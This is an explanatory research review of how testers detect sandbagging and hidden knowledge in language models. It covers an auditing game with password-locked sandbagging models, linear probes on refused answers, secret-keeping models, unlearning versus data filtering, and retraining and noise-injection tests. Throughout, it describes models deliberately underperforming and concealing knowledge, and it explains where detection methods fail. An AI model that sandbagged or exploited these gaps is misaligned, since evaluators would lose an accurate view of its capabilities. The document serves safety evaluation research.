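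The blue team made the opposite mistake with Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the red team had padded to make it appear to have more parameters. The blue team expected more from a larger model and took Yew's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging. Cedar, the sandbagging model that the blue team had trusted, also looked like a large model with a small model's abilities. Predicting a model's abilities from its size is therefore useful only if the tester can confirm the size and knows how the developer trained the model.

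Automated transcript readers made similar errors. One suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9 per cent on the science test, might have aimed for a score near 50 to avoid suspicion, but Baobab was not sandbagging. With enough transcripts to search, a reader who expects sandbagging can usually find something that looks like evidence of it.

Changing the prompt worked no better. The blue team tried at least 16 different instructions, hoping that a sandbagger would improve more than an honest model. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and honest models sometimes improved when given instructions unrelated to the task.

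Asking models to confess didn't work either, and later research suggests that a confession would be weak evidence of sandbagging anyway. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including Cedar and Oak. Two ordinary models falsely confessed, Llama 3.3 70B on three questions and Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other ordinary models made no false confessions.

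### One correct answer

Training was much more effective. The blue team repeatedly trained a model it suspected of holding back on a single example of a stronger model solving a task correctly. This restored Cedar's full performance, and its score on each test rose by roughly as much as it had been holding back. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's computer security test, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

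An improvement of this kind doesn't prove sandbagging, because some honest models improved too. One example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 per cent, because their opponent always made the same replies and they could copy the winning moves. A real sandbagger can also improve by more than it was hiding. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, far less than the training did.

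The most useful result for learning about a target from related tasks comes from training a model on one task and testing it on another. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a science question raised its computer security score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't improve its computer security score. Related tasks could therefore expose a model that sandbagged broadly, but not one that sandbagged on a single subject. The honest reference model also improved on reasoning after training on programming, so improvement on a different task isn't proof of sandbagging.

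We can't tell from the game how often these methods would succeed in practice, because it involved one blue team and only ten models, including those in the practice game. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. But a model that had to work out when to sandbag might do so in its written reasoning, where a tester could read it. Cedar and Oak didn't need to work this out because their sandbagging was automatic.

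If training on one example restores a model's full performance, a tester can measure the ability without first proving that the model was hiding it. But the AI Security Institute's summary of the results, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that outside testers often can't train the models they are given, and that some open-ended tasks have no perfect answer to train on. It also argues that detection is worthwhile even where training works, because a model that sandbags may be deceiving its developers in other ways.

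## Can a model's internal states reveal an answer it refuses to give?

A model that declines to answer a question still processes it, and anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations it computes. If those activations contain the answer, a tester may be able to read it from them, usually with a probe. Probes don't guarantee success, though. The blue team in the auditing game used them in its first phase and still came to trust Cedar.

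### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester asks a model to estimate how corrupt each country is, from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), and the model refuses. A linear probe can produce an estimate in five steps.

1. Give the model a neutral sentence about each country, such as "This document describes Norway", which doesn't mention corruption.
2. Record the activations at the end of the sentence. Each layer of the model yields a list of a few thousand numbers.
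3. Obtain a reference answer for each country.
4. Using some of the countries, fit a linear regression, which gives each of those numbers a weight so that the weighted sum comes close to the reference answer.
5. Apply the weights to the remaining countries and see how well the predictions correlate with their reference answers.

The weights come from the formula

*w* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*y*

where each row of *A* holds the activations for one country, *y* is the list of reference answers, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are far more activations than countries, so an unrestricted regression could fit any list of answers perfectly, even a random one. Testing on held-out countries shows whether the probe has learned anything that carries over.

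### Predicting what three models decline to say

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this on three open-weight models with about two to nine billion parameters: two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Yi-6B-Chat. They asked about 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The questions covered topics such as homicide rates, income and average IQ, and the models refused 63 per cent of the time on average. Some refusals had little to do with danger; for example, the smaller Gemma model declined to give a country's population 83 per cent of the time.

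The reference answers were the ones the models gave when the researchers bypassed their refusals. Many of the questions have no reliable true answer, and the researchers endorse none of the models' figures. A high correlation therefore means the probe predicted what the model would say, whether or not that answer was true.

For a country's average IQ, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, the larger Gemma model's correlations were around 0.7 on most attributes and sometimes above 0.9. The other two models did much worse, though they often reached about 0.6. Probes also did worse on political leaders and invented people. All these figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they are a little too high, because the best of many layers does well partly by chance.

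The researchers then trained probes on base models, which answer directly because developers have not yet trained them to follow instructions and refuse requests. When the researchers applied these probes to the finished models' activations, the predictions were about as good as before for many attributes, but often much worse for leaders and invented people. The information used by the successful probes was apparently still present after the models had been trained to refuse. A tester who has the base model could therefore train a probe without getting the finished model to give any of the answers it refuses to give.

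### Does the probe find the answer or work it out?

The activations for Norway presumably encode that it is rich, European and democratic. A regression probe could use those facts to estimate Norway's corruption score even if the model itself contained no estimate of corruption. The probe's success would then show only that the probe can infer the answer from other information in the model. This is the usual inference from related facts, made with activations instead of test scores.

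Much simpler systems can support such estimates. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites earlier work with Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. A regression on those numbers can predict the population and GDP of countries and cities. One study the paper cites found that three early language models were no better than Word2Vec at predicting where cities are. Word2Vec can't answer questions, so predicting a country's GDP from its numbers doesn't show that it is withholding the answer.

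Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, found a probe that picked up an attribute other than the one it was trained to predict. They trained one probe to predict the year a person was born and another to predict the year the person started work. The second probe predicted birth years better than the first did.

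To separate two attributes, they used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for a third:

*r*(*ŷ*, *y* | *z*) = [*r*(*ŷ*, *y*) − *r*(*ŷ*, *z*) *r*(*y*, *z*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*ŷ*, *z*)²)(1 − *r*(*y*, *z*)²)]

Here *ŷ* is the probe's prediction, *y* is the attribute it should predict and *z* is the other attribute. Suppose a corruption probe's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the model's own answers and at 0.85 with national income, and the answers correlate at 0.9 with income. The partial correlation is then (0.8 − 0.765) / 0.23, or about 0.15, so income accounts for nearly all of the original 0.8 correlation.

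In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-year probe's correlation with real work years fell below 0.2 after controlling for birth year. Its correlation with birth years stayed above 0.4 after controlling for work year, so the probe was mostly tracking birth year. By contrast, a probe for the population of places kept a correlation above 0.7 after controlling for their area. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode well-known attributes more strongly, and that lesser-known ones get mixed up with them.

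Shrivastava and Holtzman's main analysis doesn't adjust for wealth or region in this way. Several controls would help show what their probes were detecting.

- **Known correlates.** Predict the reference answers from income, region and population alone, and see how much the activations add.
- **Word vectors.** Fit the same regression to Word2Vec's numbers. If it does as well, the probe is no evidence that the model holds the answer.
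- **Whole groups held out.** *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains its probes on seven types of scenario and tests them on an eighth. With countries, a tester could leave out all of South America, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a South American country and predicting the regional average.
- **Exceptions.** Look at countries where the model's answer is far from what wealth and region would suggest. A probe that relies on wealth will get these wrong, and in a predictable direction.
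- **Intervention.** Change the activations in the direction the probe has found, and see whether the model's answers change to match. This matters because, as *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes, an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. But pushing one numerical attribute can shift others too, so even this control isn't clean.

The exceptions are probably the most informative, but a model that has not learned a country's corruption score may estimate one from the country's wealth when pressed for an answer. Its answers would then follow wealth closely, leaving few exceptions to examine, and the probe and the model would both be estimating corruption in the same way.

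Shrivastava and Holtzman offer a different kind of evidence. They asked the models to compare up to 15,000 random pairs for each attribute, for example by saying which of two countries has more income inequality. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a score *s* such that *i* beats *j* with probability

e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ))

For two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women, these scores correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7 in the larger Gemma model. The researchers conclude that the models use the information the probes decode.

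The comparisons don't answer the objection, because a model that compares countries by wealth will agree with a probe that reads wealth. They show that the models' estimates are fairly consistent across different kinds of question, which would be surprising if the models were making up numbers. The models usually refused to make the comparisons too, and the researchers had to get past those refusals, so the experiment isn't an example of refused information appearing in ordinary answers.

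### Answers a model can rank but doesn't write

The objection is weaker for facts that are hard to guess. Knowing where someone lives and what they do barely narrows down their spouse's name. Gekhman and colleagues chose facts of this kind, about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, to measure hidden knowledge. They define a model as having hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks right answers above wrong ones better than any external score does.

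They put about 1,700 questions to three models of seven to nine billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If the reference answer wasn't in the sample, which happened for 64 per cent of the questions, they added it. They tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

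The probe was trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, it might have learned to detect whether the model knows about a subject, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

The internal score was higher than the best external one for every model and every type of fact, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to check an answer. A tester who can't see the activations should therefore ask a model to judge proposed answers as well as to produce its own.

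One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it occasionally wrote "Volvo". The probe ranked both of these right answers above all four wrong ones. Gemma's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairings of a right answer with a wrong one.

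In more extreme cases, a model never wrote a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. This happened for 9 per cent of questions, or 7.2 per cent when counting only those where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. On the questions about spouses, the researchers' counts average more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. A probe that had only learned to prefer answers the model was likely to write would have ranked these right answers low.

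Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, so a gap between internal and external scores is ordinary. It is evidence of sandbagging only if it is much larger than the gap on comparable harmless facts.

Much of this knowledge would also be useless to someone who didn't already have the answer, because the probe can only rank the candidates it is given. Using the probe to choose among a model's own samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy reached 32.0 per cent when the researchers added the right answers that were missing from the samples.

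Gekhman and colleagues left related facts out of their definition. They mention that a model might have to know Paris is a city in France before we say it knows Paris is France's capital. Checking such facts would help show whether a high rank reflects knowledge or a lucky association.

### Training a probe on honest answers

A tester who doesn't know the answers to the sensitive questions can train a probe on questions whose answers are easy to check. But the probe may no longer work when the model stops being truthful.

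In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, the sum treated as correct was the true sum with its first digit increased by one. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

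They measured a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent, an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The figure ranged from 40 per cent for science questions to 92 per cent for the two best sets. This range excludes two sets, about capitals and authors, where the floor and ceiling were too close together for the figure to mean much. Probes on the middle layers transferred best.

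This is encouraging for testers, because it shows a probe can keep tracking the truth when the model's output doesn't. But each model still had to answer Alice's questions correctly, so training favored preserving the knowledge. Alice and Bob also answered the same kinds of question. A tester who trained a probe on optics and applied it to rainbows would need it to work on a new subject as well as in a dishonest context.

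### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can avoid the problem of correlated attributes by giving a model an arbitrary secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another treats the user as a woman, or as a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an instruction written in code but won't reveal what the instruction says.

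A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. On ordinary conversations, it usually did better when the researchers also gave it words or concepts extracted from the secret-keeper's activations. As a control, they extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which hadn't learned the secret. This didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except in the third case, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions. The control shows that the useful signal came from the secret, whereas a country's wealth would show up in both models.

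When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the methods that read activations still helped with the gender and the coded instruction, but not with the secret word. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its secret. In two of the three cases, methods that used only the model's text worked much better, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time.

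An implanted secret can also be unrealistically easy to read from a model's activations. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models almost entirely on material about the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and reading the activations then worked less well.

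Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that many test models reveal their knowledge too easily to be a good test of any method. They built a model that withholds only the kinds of code flaws that a weaker overseer would usually miss. Its knowledge is much harder to elicit than that of earlier models, but its hidden written reasoning often names the flaw, which shows that the knowledge is still there. They didn't test methods that read activations, so nobody knows whether a probe would work on this model.

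### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning could leave knowledge in a model's activations and merely stop it from reaching the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show how, in a paper that shares its main title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, with Wei and colleagues' study of related facts. In the last step of its computation, a model turns its activations *R* into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

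*V* = *WR* + *b*

Only the differences between scores affect which word comes next, so if moving *R* in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the output stays the same. A model could store any amount of information along that direction without affecting any word it produces.

To find out whether this happens, they trained a small decoder on each layer of several unlearned models. The decoder writes out an answer, whereas an ordinary probe only predicts a number or a category. One question was about the year a television presenter had hosted a party. After unlearning, the model answered 2004, but the decoder on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. Li and colleagues had tested their unlearning method with linear probes on WMDP's biology questions, and it had looked successful, but the decoders recovered a good deal of the material.

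The objection about inferable answers applies here too. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each decoder on 80 per cent of the questions that the model was supposed to forget and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. In one benchmark, 400 questions concern 20 invented authors. The researchers don't mention putting all the questions about each author in the same set. If they didn't, the decoder could have learned about an author from the training questions and used that to answer the test questions.

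The missing control is a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' model, trained on text without the relevant biology documents, would be a good choice. If a decoder recovered as much from that model as from one whose knowledge had been removed by unlearning, the answers would be coming from the decoder's training. Retraining the model, another method in the same paper, has a similar problem.

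### Why a failed probe doesn't show absence

A probe can fail even if the model has the answer. A linear probe may be too simple, as the unlearning results suggest, or the tester may have probed the wrong layer. Results also depend on the prompt. In Takagi and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, probes reached an average correlation of 0.74 when the prompt named only the person or place and 0.82 when it asked about the attribute. A neutral sentence about Norway may not lead the model to retrieve the country's corruption score, and a direct question may make the model refuse without retrieving it.

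Unreliable reference answers may also make a probe less accurate. If a model gives a different figure each time someone asks for a politician's net worth, no probe can predict the figures well. Some answers also aren't in the activations until the model works them out. A model that can derive the angular radius of a rainbow in a page of algebra doesn't necessarily represent "42 degrees" when it reads the word "rainbow".

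A probe's failure is more informative if the same method has worked on related knowledge. Suppose a probe succeeds on 80 per cent of the attributes that a model states openly and, because of correlated facts, on 30 per cent of those it doesn't know. If the tester initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model knows the answer, a failed probe lowers that to about 11 per cent, and a successful one raises it to about 53 per cent.

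Those figures apply only if a refused answer is as easy to read from the model's internal states as one it gives openly. If refusing keeps the answer inactive half the time, so that the probe finds only 40 per cent of the answers a model holds, failing to find an answer lowers the probability that the model holds it only to about 27 per cent.

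## Is the missing knowledge hidden or absent?

A low score or a failed probe leaves testers unsure whether a model has hidden knowledge or never learned it. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI published two models that both scored 24.4 per cent on the fill-in version of WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25. One was trained on almost no text about the subject, while the other learned about it and was then trained to suppress that knowledge. The two also performed similarly on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

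### Training without the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained these models from scratch to test whether data filtering produces real ignorance. Every model in the series has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings, so large differences in their knowledge should come from the training text.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers that experts had marked as relevant to WMDP's biology questions. A document with at least two of those terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates whether the document is about the unwanted subject. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training text, or about 34.5 million documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the main text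 but uses the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, which contain much more science. It removed 5.0 per cent of the documents there, and the strong filter removed 9.4 per cent.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page accompanying the models, gives their scores. The suppressed model is a copy of the unfiltered one that has undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model to scramble its activations when the input involves the unwanted subject.

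| Model | MMLU | Average of four general tests | WMDP biology, robust set | WMDP biology, fill-in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 44.8 | 57.9 | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 43.2 | 55.5 | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Unfiltered, then suppressed | 42.7 | 56.4 | 27.4 | 24.4 |

Filtering barely changed the average score on the general tests, which are MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. The weak filter's small gain came mostly from one reading test. On the 1,076 fill-in questions, someone guessing at random would score between about 22 and 28 per cent in 95 tests out of 100, so neither filtered model clearly did better than chance.

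Both did beat chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. The models may have kept some knowledge, or some of those questions may still be guessable. O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filtered models just had less exposure to exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the filter. Each model gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

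The suppressed model scored lower on the robust set than the models that were never trained on the subject. Li and colleagues' unlearned models showed the same pattern, but the comparison here is fairer because the models share a design and training settings. Scoring below a model that lacks the knowledge is therefore a possible sign of suppression.

### Why related knowledge gives the wrong answer here

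A tester who relied on related knowledge would probably have misjudged the filtered models. They do about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, so the tester would have expected them to know as much about the filtered subject. When they fell short, the tester might have suspected concealment, although the models actually lacked the knowledge.

Filtering could have damaged the models' knowledge of biology as a whole without much effect on their overall MMLU score. Only about 450 of the 14,042 questions are on high-school or college biology, so even a ten-point loss there would lower the total by about a third of a point. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested the models on those questions separately. Filtering had only a minor effect on those scores, although the models lost closely related specialist knowledge.

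The residual test, which compares a score with a prediction from other scores, would probably have missed the gap. The filtered models scored 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered one on the two biology tests, which is less than the 13.5 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 90 per cent interval extends on either side of a prediction. The gap is small because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on the fill-in set, so a stronger model could show a larger one.

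Filtering might also work less well on a stronger model, which might infer some of the filtered facts from harmless text, as fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities. O'Brien and colleagues' models are small and had little training by current standards, so their results don't show how well filtering would work on the leading models of late 2026.

### How far does the damage spread?

A document about a dangerous subject usually contains harmless information too. The list of blocked terms includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing. In the researchers' checks, the list flagged 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but between 42 and 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The strong filter probably removed a good deal of ordinary immunology and medicine along with the dangerous material.

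More precise filtering removes less text but may leave some knowledge behind. One version used the classifier throughout, with a lenient threshold, and removed 0.9 per cent of the main text and 2.0 per cent of the last part. The resulting model scored 29.4 per cent on the fill-in set, losing about three fifths of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. A stricter threshold lowered the score to 25.7 per cent and removed over nine tenths of the margin. Knowledge can therefore be partly absent, so a tester who finds a few correct answers can't conclude that the rest are hidden.

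How a model's weakness spreads across related subjects could help distinguish filtering from sandbagging. Filtering should leave a model weakest on the target, somewhat weak on close neighbours, and normal on distant ones. A model that sandbags on one subject could give excellent answers even on close neighbours and do badly only on the target. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of ordinary biology because these subjects overlap with WMDP, so we don't know how abruptly their models' performance drops near the target. To find out, a tester would need questions on those subjects.

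Suppression can also cause damage that is harder to predict. A simpler version of circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score by 5.3 points on a test of choosing sensible continuations for everyday situations. Neither the strong nor the weak filter changed that score by more than 0.2 points. The version in the table above, which adds a second kind of training, lowered it by only 0.8 points, so a model without this damage may still be suppressed.

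### Giving the model the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of relevant papers, then tested the filtered and unfiltered models on them with and without the abstracts. According to their summary of the work, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Its remaining knowledge of biology and English was apparently enough to understand the text.

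Filtering is limited as a safeguard because a filtered model connected to a search engine may answer questions that it couldn't answer alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could search for the document without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a fact someone can look up, but less so for a paper that a novice couldn't understand without help.

Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking tended to fail to answer correctly even with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Missing knowledge doesn't explain that failure. An evaluator can test for such failures without access to the model's weights by giving the model a passage about rainbows that contains the answer and comparing its score with its score on equally difficult passages about optics. If the model can use the optics passages but not the rainbow ones, something other than missing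 knowledge is causing the failure.

A model that correctly answers questions about a supplied passage may still be sandbagging by withholding what it remembers. O'Brien and colleagues also found that no combination of filtering and circuit breaking held up when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

### Training that restores and training that teaches

Further training can teach a model new knowledge as well as restore suppressed knowledge, so the most informative comparison in the study used training that was unlikely to teach the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles and retested them on WMDP. The suppressed models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. If the articles had contained the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, so the suppressed models must already have had the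 knowledge.

Training on the subject itself is harder to interpret. The researchers trained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps, each a single update to the model's parameters. The suppressed models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small fraction of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still below the unfiltered model at the end. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

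This makes filtering much more durable than suppression, but 300 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more, and they expect getting good enough data to be the main obstacle. Since the papers taught the subject, the result measures how much training a filtered model needs to gain the knowledge, rather than directly measuring how much it had before.

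Training can raise a score without restoring or teaching any facts. The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers with false information, expecting models trained on them to do worse, but fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A small improvement after training is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, at least on a multiple-choice test.

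### A test with independent facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a four-step test that avoids teaching the model the answers.

1. Collect facts that the model knew before unlearning and that can't be guessed from one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, *T* and *V*, and retrain the model on *T* only.
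4. Test the model on *V*.

If unlearning erased both sets, learning *T* again shouldn't help with *V*. But if unlearning only taught the model to hold back answers of a certain kind, retraining on *T* may undo this and bring back the facts in *V* too. The test uses neighbours in a new way. The facts in *T* matter because the same training hid both sets, even though they give no clue to the answers in *V*.

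This only works if the facts are independent. Suppose *T* includes the fact that a rainbow has a radius of 42 degrees, and *V* includes the question of how high the sun can be before rainbows disappear for someone on level ground. A model that relearned the fact could work out the answer, and the tester would mistake its deduction for a recovered memory. By contrast, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

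Independent facts are hard to collect. Deeb and Roger started with 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security and kept only 785. They removed questions that tested a skill and pairs that were too similar, such as two about the same program in a 2014 Jeep. They filtered aggressively on purpose, and most of the questions they removed were probably fine. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and the birth years of people with randomly generated names.

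### What would it mean to remove a fact?

Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights after its original training, and *U* the unlearning process. Unlearning has fully removed the information if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

which means that the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine many worlds, half with each founding date, and suppose someone trains a model in each world and then applies unlearning. If the information is gone, nobody could examine one of the resulting models and do better than a coin toss at saying which kind of world it came from.

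We can put a number on what remains. If someone with the weights can guess the year correctly a fraction *a* of the time, the weights hold at least

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

bits of information about it, for *a* of at least one half. This comes to 0.53 bits when *a* is 90 per cent and 0.03 bits when it is 60 per cent. At 50 per cent it is zero, but that is only a minimum, because someone with a better method might still extract the answer. A successful recovery therefore proves that the information is present, while a failed one doesn't prove that it is absent.

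The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A rough sense of history is enough to tell that the World Health Organization isn't a million years old, so a model could answer that question correctly without having stored the founding date.

### How much comes back?

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One makes the chosen text less likely while training the model to keep other text, one scrambles the model's activations on the chosen subject, and one trains the model on wrong answers. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others, and repeated this with a different split. They measured success by the recovery rate:

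recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. These results are for versions of unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. In one case of stronger unlearning, accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, but retraining still recovered most of the facts the researchers had tried to remove.

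A recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge has come back, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model gets 70 per cent of four-choice questions right, and the unlearned model gets 63 per cent after retraining. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90 per cent. If we subtract the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both scores, the rate is 38/45, or about 84 per cent. A model that knew nothing would still have an unadjusted recovery rate of about 36 per cent, so a rate of zero isn't the right standard for complete removal.

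This affects how we should read the one clear exception, the invented birth years. They weren't in Llama's original training, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods then gave recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned these birth years got at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the model that had learned them was nearly perfect, as fine-tuned models in a related experiment were, those two methods may have removed almost everything this test could detect.

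Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Wu and colleagues' experiment with invented families, like many other unlearning experiments, also uses facts taught by fine-tuning, so these results may make removal look easier than it would be for facts learned in the original training. But Deeb and Roger's evidence comes from a single set of questions. In an earlier draft of their paper, retraining recovered the facts, but the data listed a few names twice with different birth years. The result reversed after a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers corrected the data.

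The test can work even when a model hides some facts and not others of the same kind. Deeb and Roger taught a model a set of birth years by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to withhold some of those birth years while still giving others. This second stage didn't change the first half, so the information should still have been there. Accuracy on the withheld birth years rose from 35 per cent before retraining to 83 per cent afterwards.

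The test works less well for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which can't be split into independent parts, so retraining a model on some coding tasks would also teach it about others. Calculating the recovery rate also requires the original model, and an outside tester who suspects sandbagging usually won't have a version that isn't holding back. The tester can still see whether the score rises after retraining, and could use a filtered model to estimate how much it would rise if the model lacked the knowledge.

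Retraining a model on a related subject may not bring out the knowledge it is hiding. In the auditing game, one correct demonstration of the task restored a sandbagging model's performance, but demonstrations of other tasks sometimes had no effect. Taylor and colleagues also found that training the models not to refuse was ineffective.

### Adding noise to the weights

Retraining needs right answers to train on. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, propose a method that doesn't. They add a small random number to the model's weights, so that each weight *w* becomes

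*w* + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

and then repeat the benchmark with larger and larger values of σ. An honest model should get steadily worse. A sandbagging model may get better at first, because the noise can disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it destroys the underlying ability. With enough noise, any model fails.

Suppose a model could score 70 per cent on a test about rainbows but sandbags and scores 25. A tester adds enough noise to stop the sandbagging on half the questions, but the noise also lowers the model's real ability to 60 per cent. This raises the expected score to 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 42.5 per cent. A model that knows nothing about rainbows would stay at about 25 per cent however much noise the tester added.

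Tice and colleagues report this pattern in models of various designs and sizes, and call it a reliable signal that doesn't depend on the type of model. In one setting, Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, underperformed without being told to, and adding noise brought out its full performance.

Later results suggest that "reliable" is too strong. The post *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect with a different model and dataset, but only for some sets of random numbers. The model most often sandbagged by skipping its reasoning and guessing. A tester who sees that in a transcript could ask for written reasoning, though the model might not comply.

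Taylor and colleagues tested noise on their own models after the auditing game, when they already knew which ones were sandbagging. They found no strong evidence that it would have helped the blue team win. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a post about the same work, describes the effect as unreliable and much weaker than in models that sandbag because of an instruction. The red team had trained its models to sandbag, which may have made the underperformance harder to disrupt.

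Trying many settings also creates false alarms. Suppose an honest model averages 60 per cent on a 100-question test, and a tester tries 20 noisy copies whose ability is unchanged. If their scores were independent, the best score would average about 69 per cent. Real copies would give many of the same answers, so the effect would be smaller. A tester should still choose the noise level on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another.

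### Can a tester establish absence?

The table compares how hidden and absent knowledge tend to respond to these tests.

| Test | Hidden knowledge | Absent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on related subjects | Often normal | Often normal, probably weaker close to the gap |
| Questions with a passage containing the answer | A suppressed model may still fail | The model usually improves |
| Training on unrelated text | May restore suppressed knowledge | No improvement |
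| Retraining on independent facts from the subject | Often restores most of it | Little improvement |
| Noise in the weights | Sometimes raises the score | No consistent improvement |

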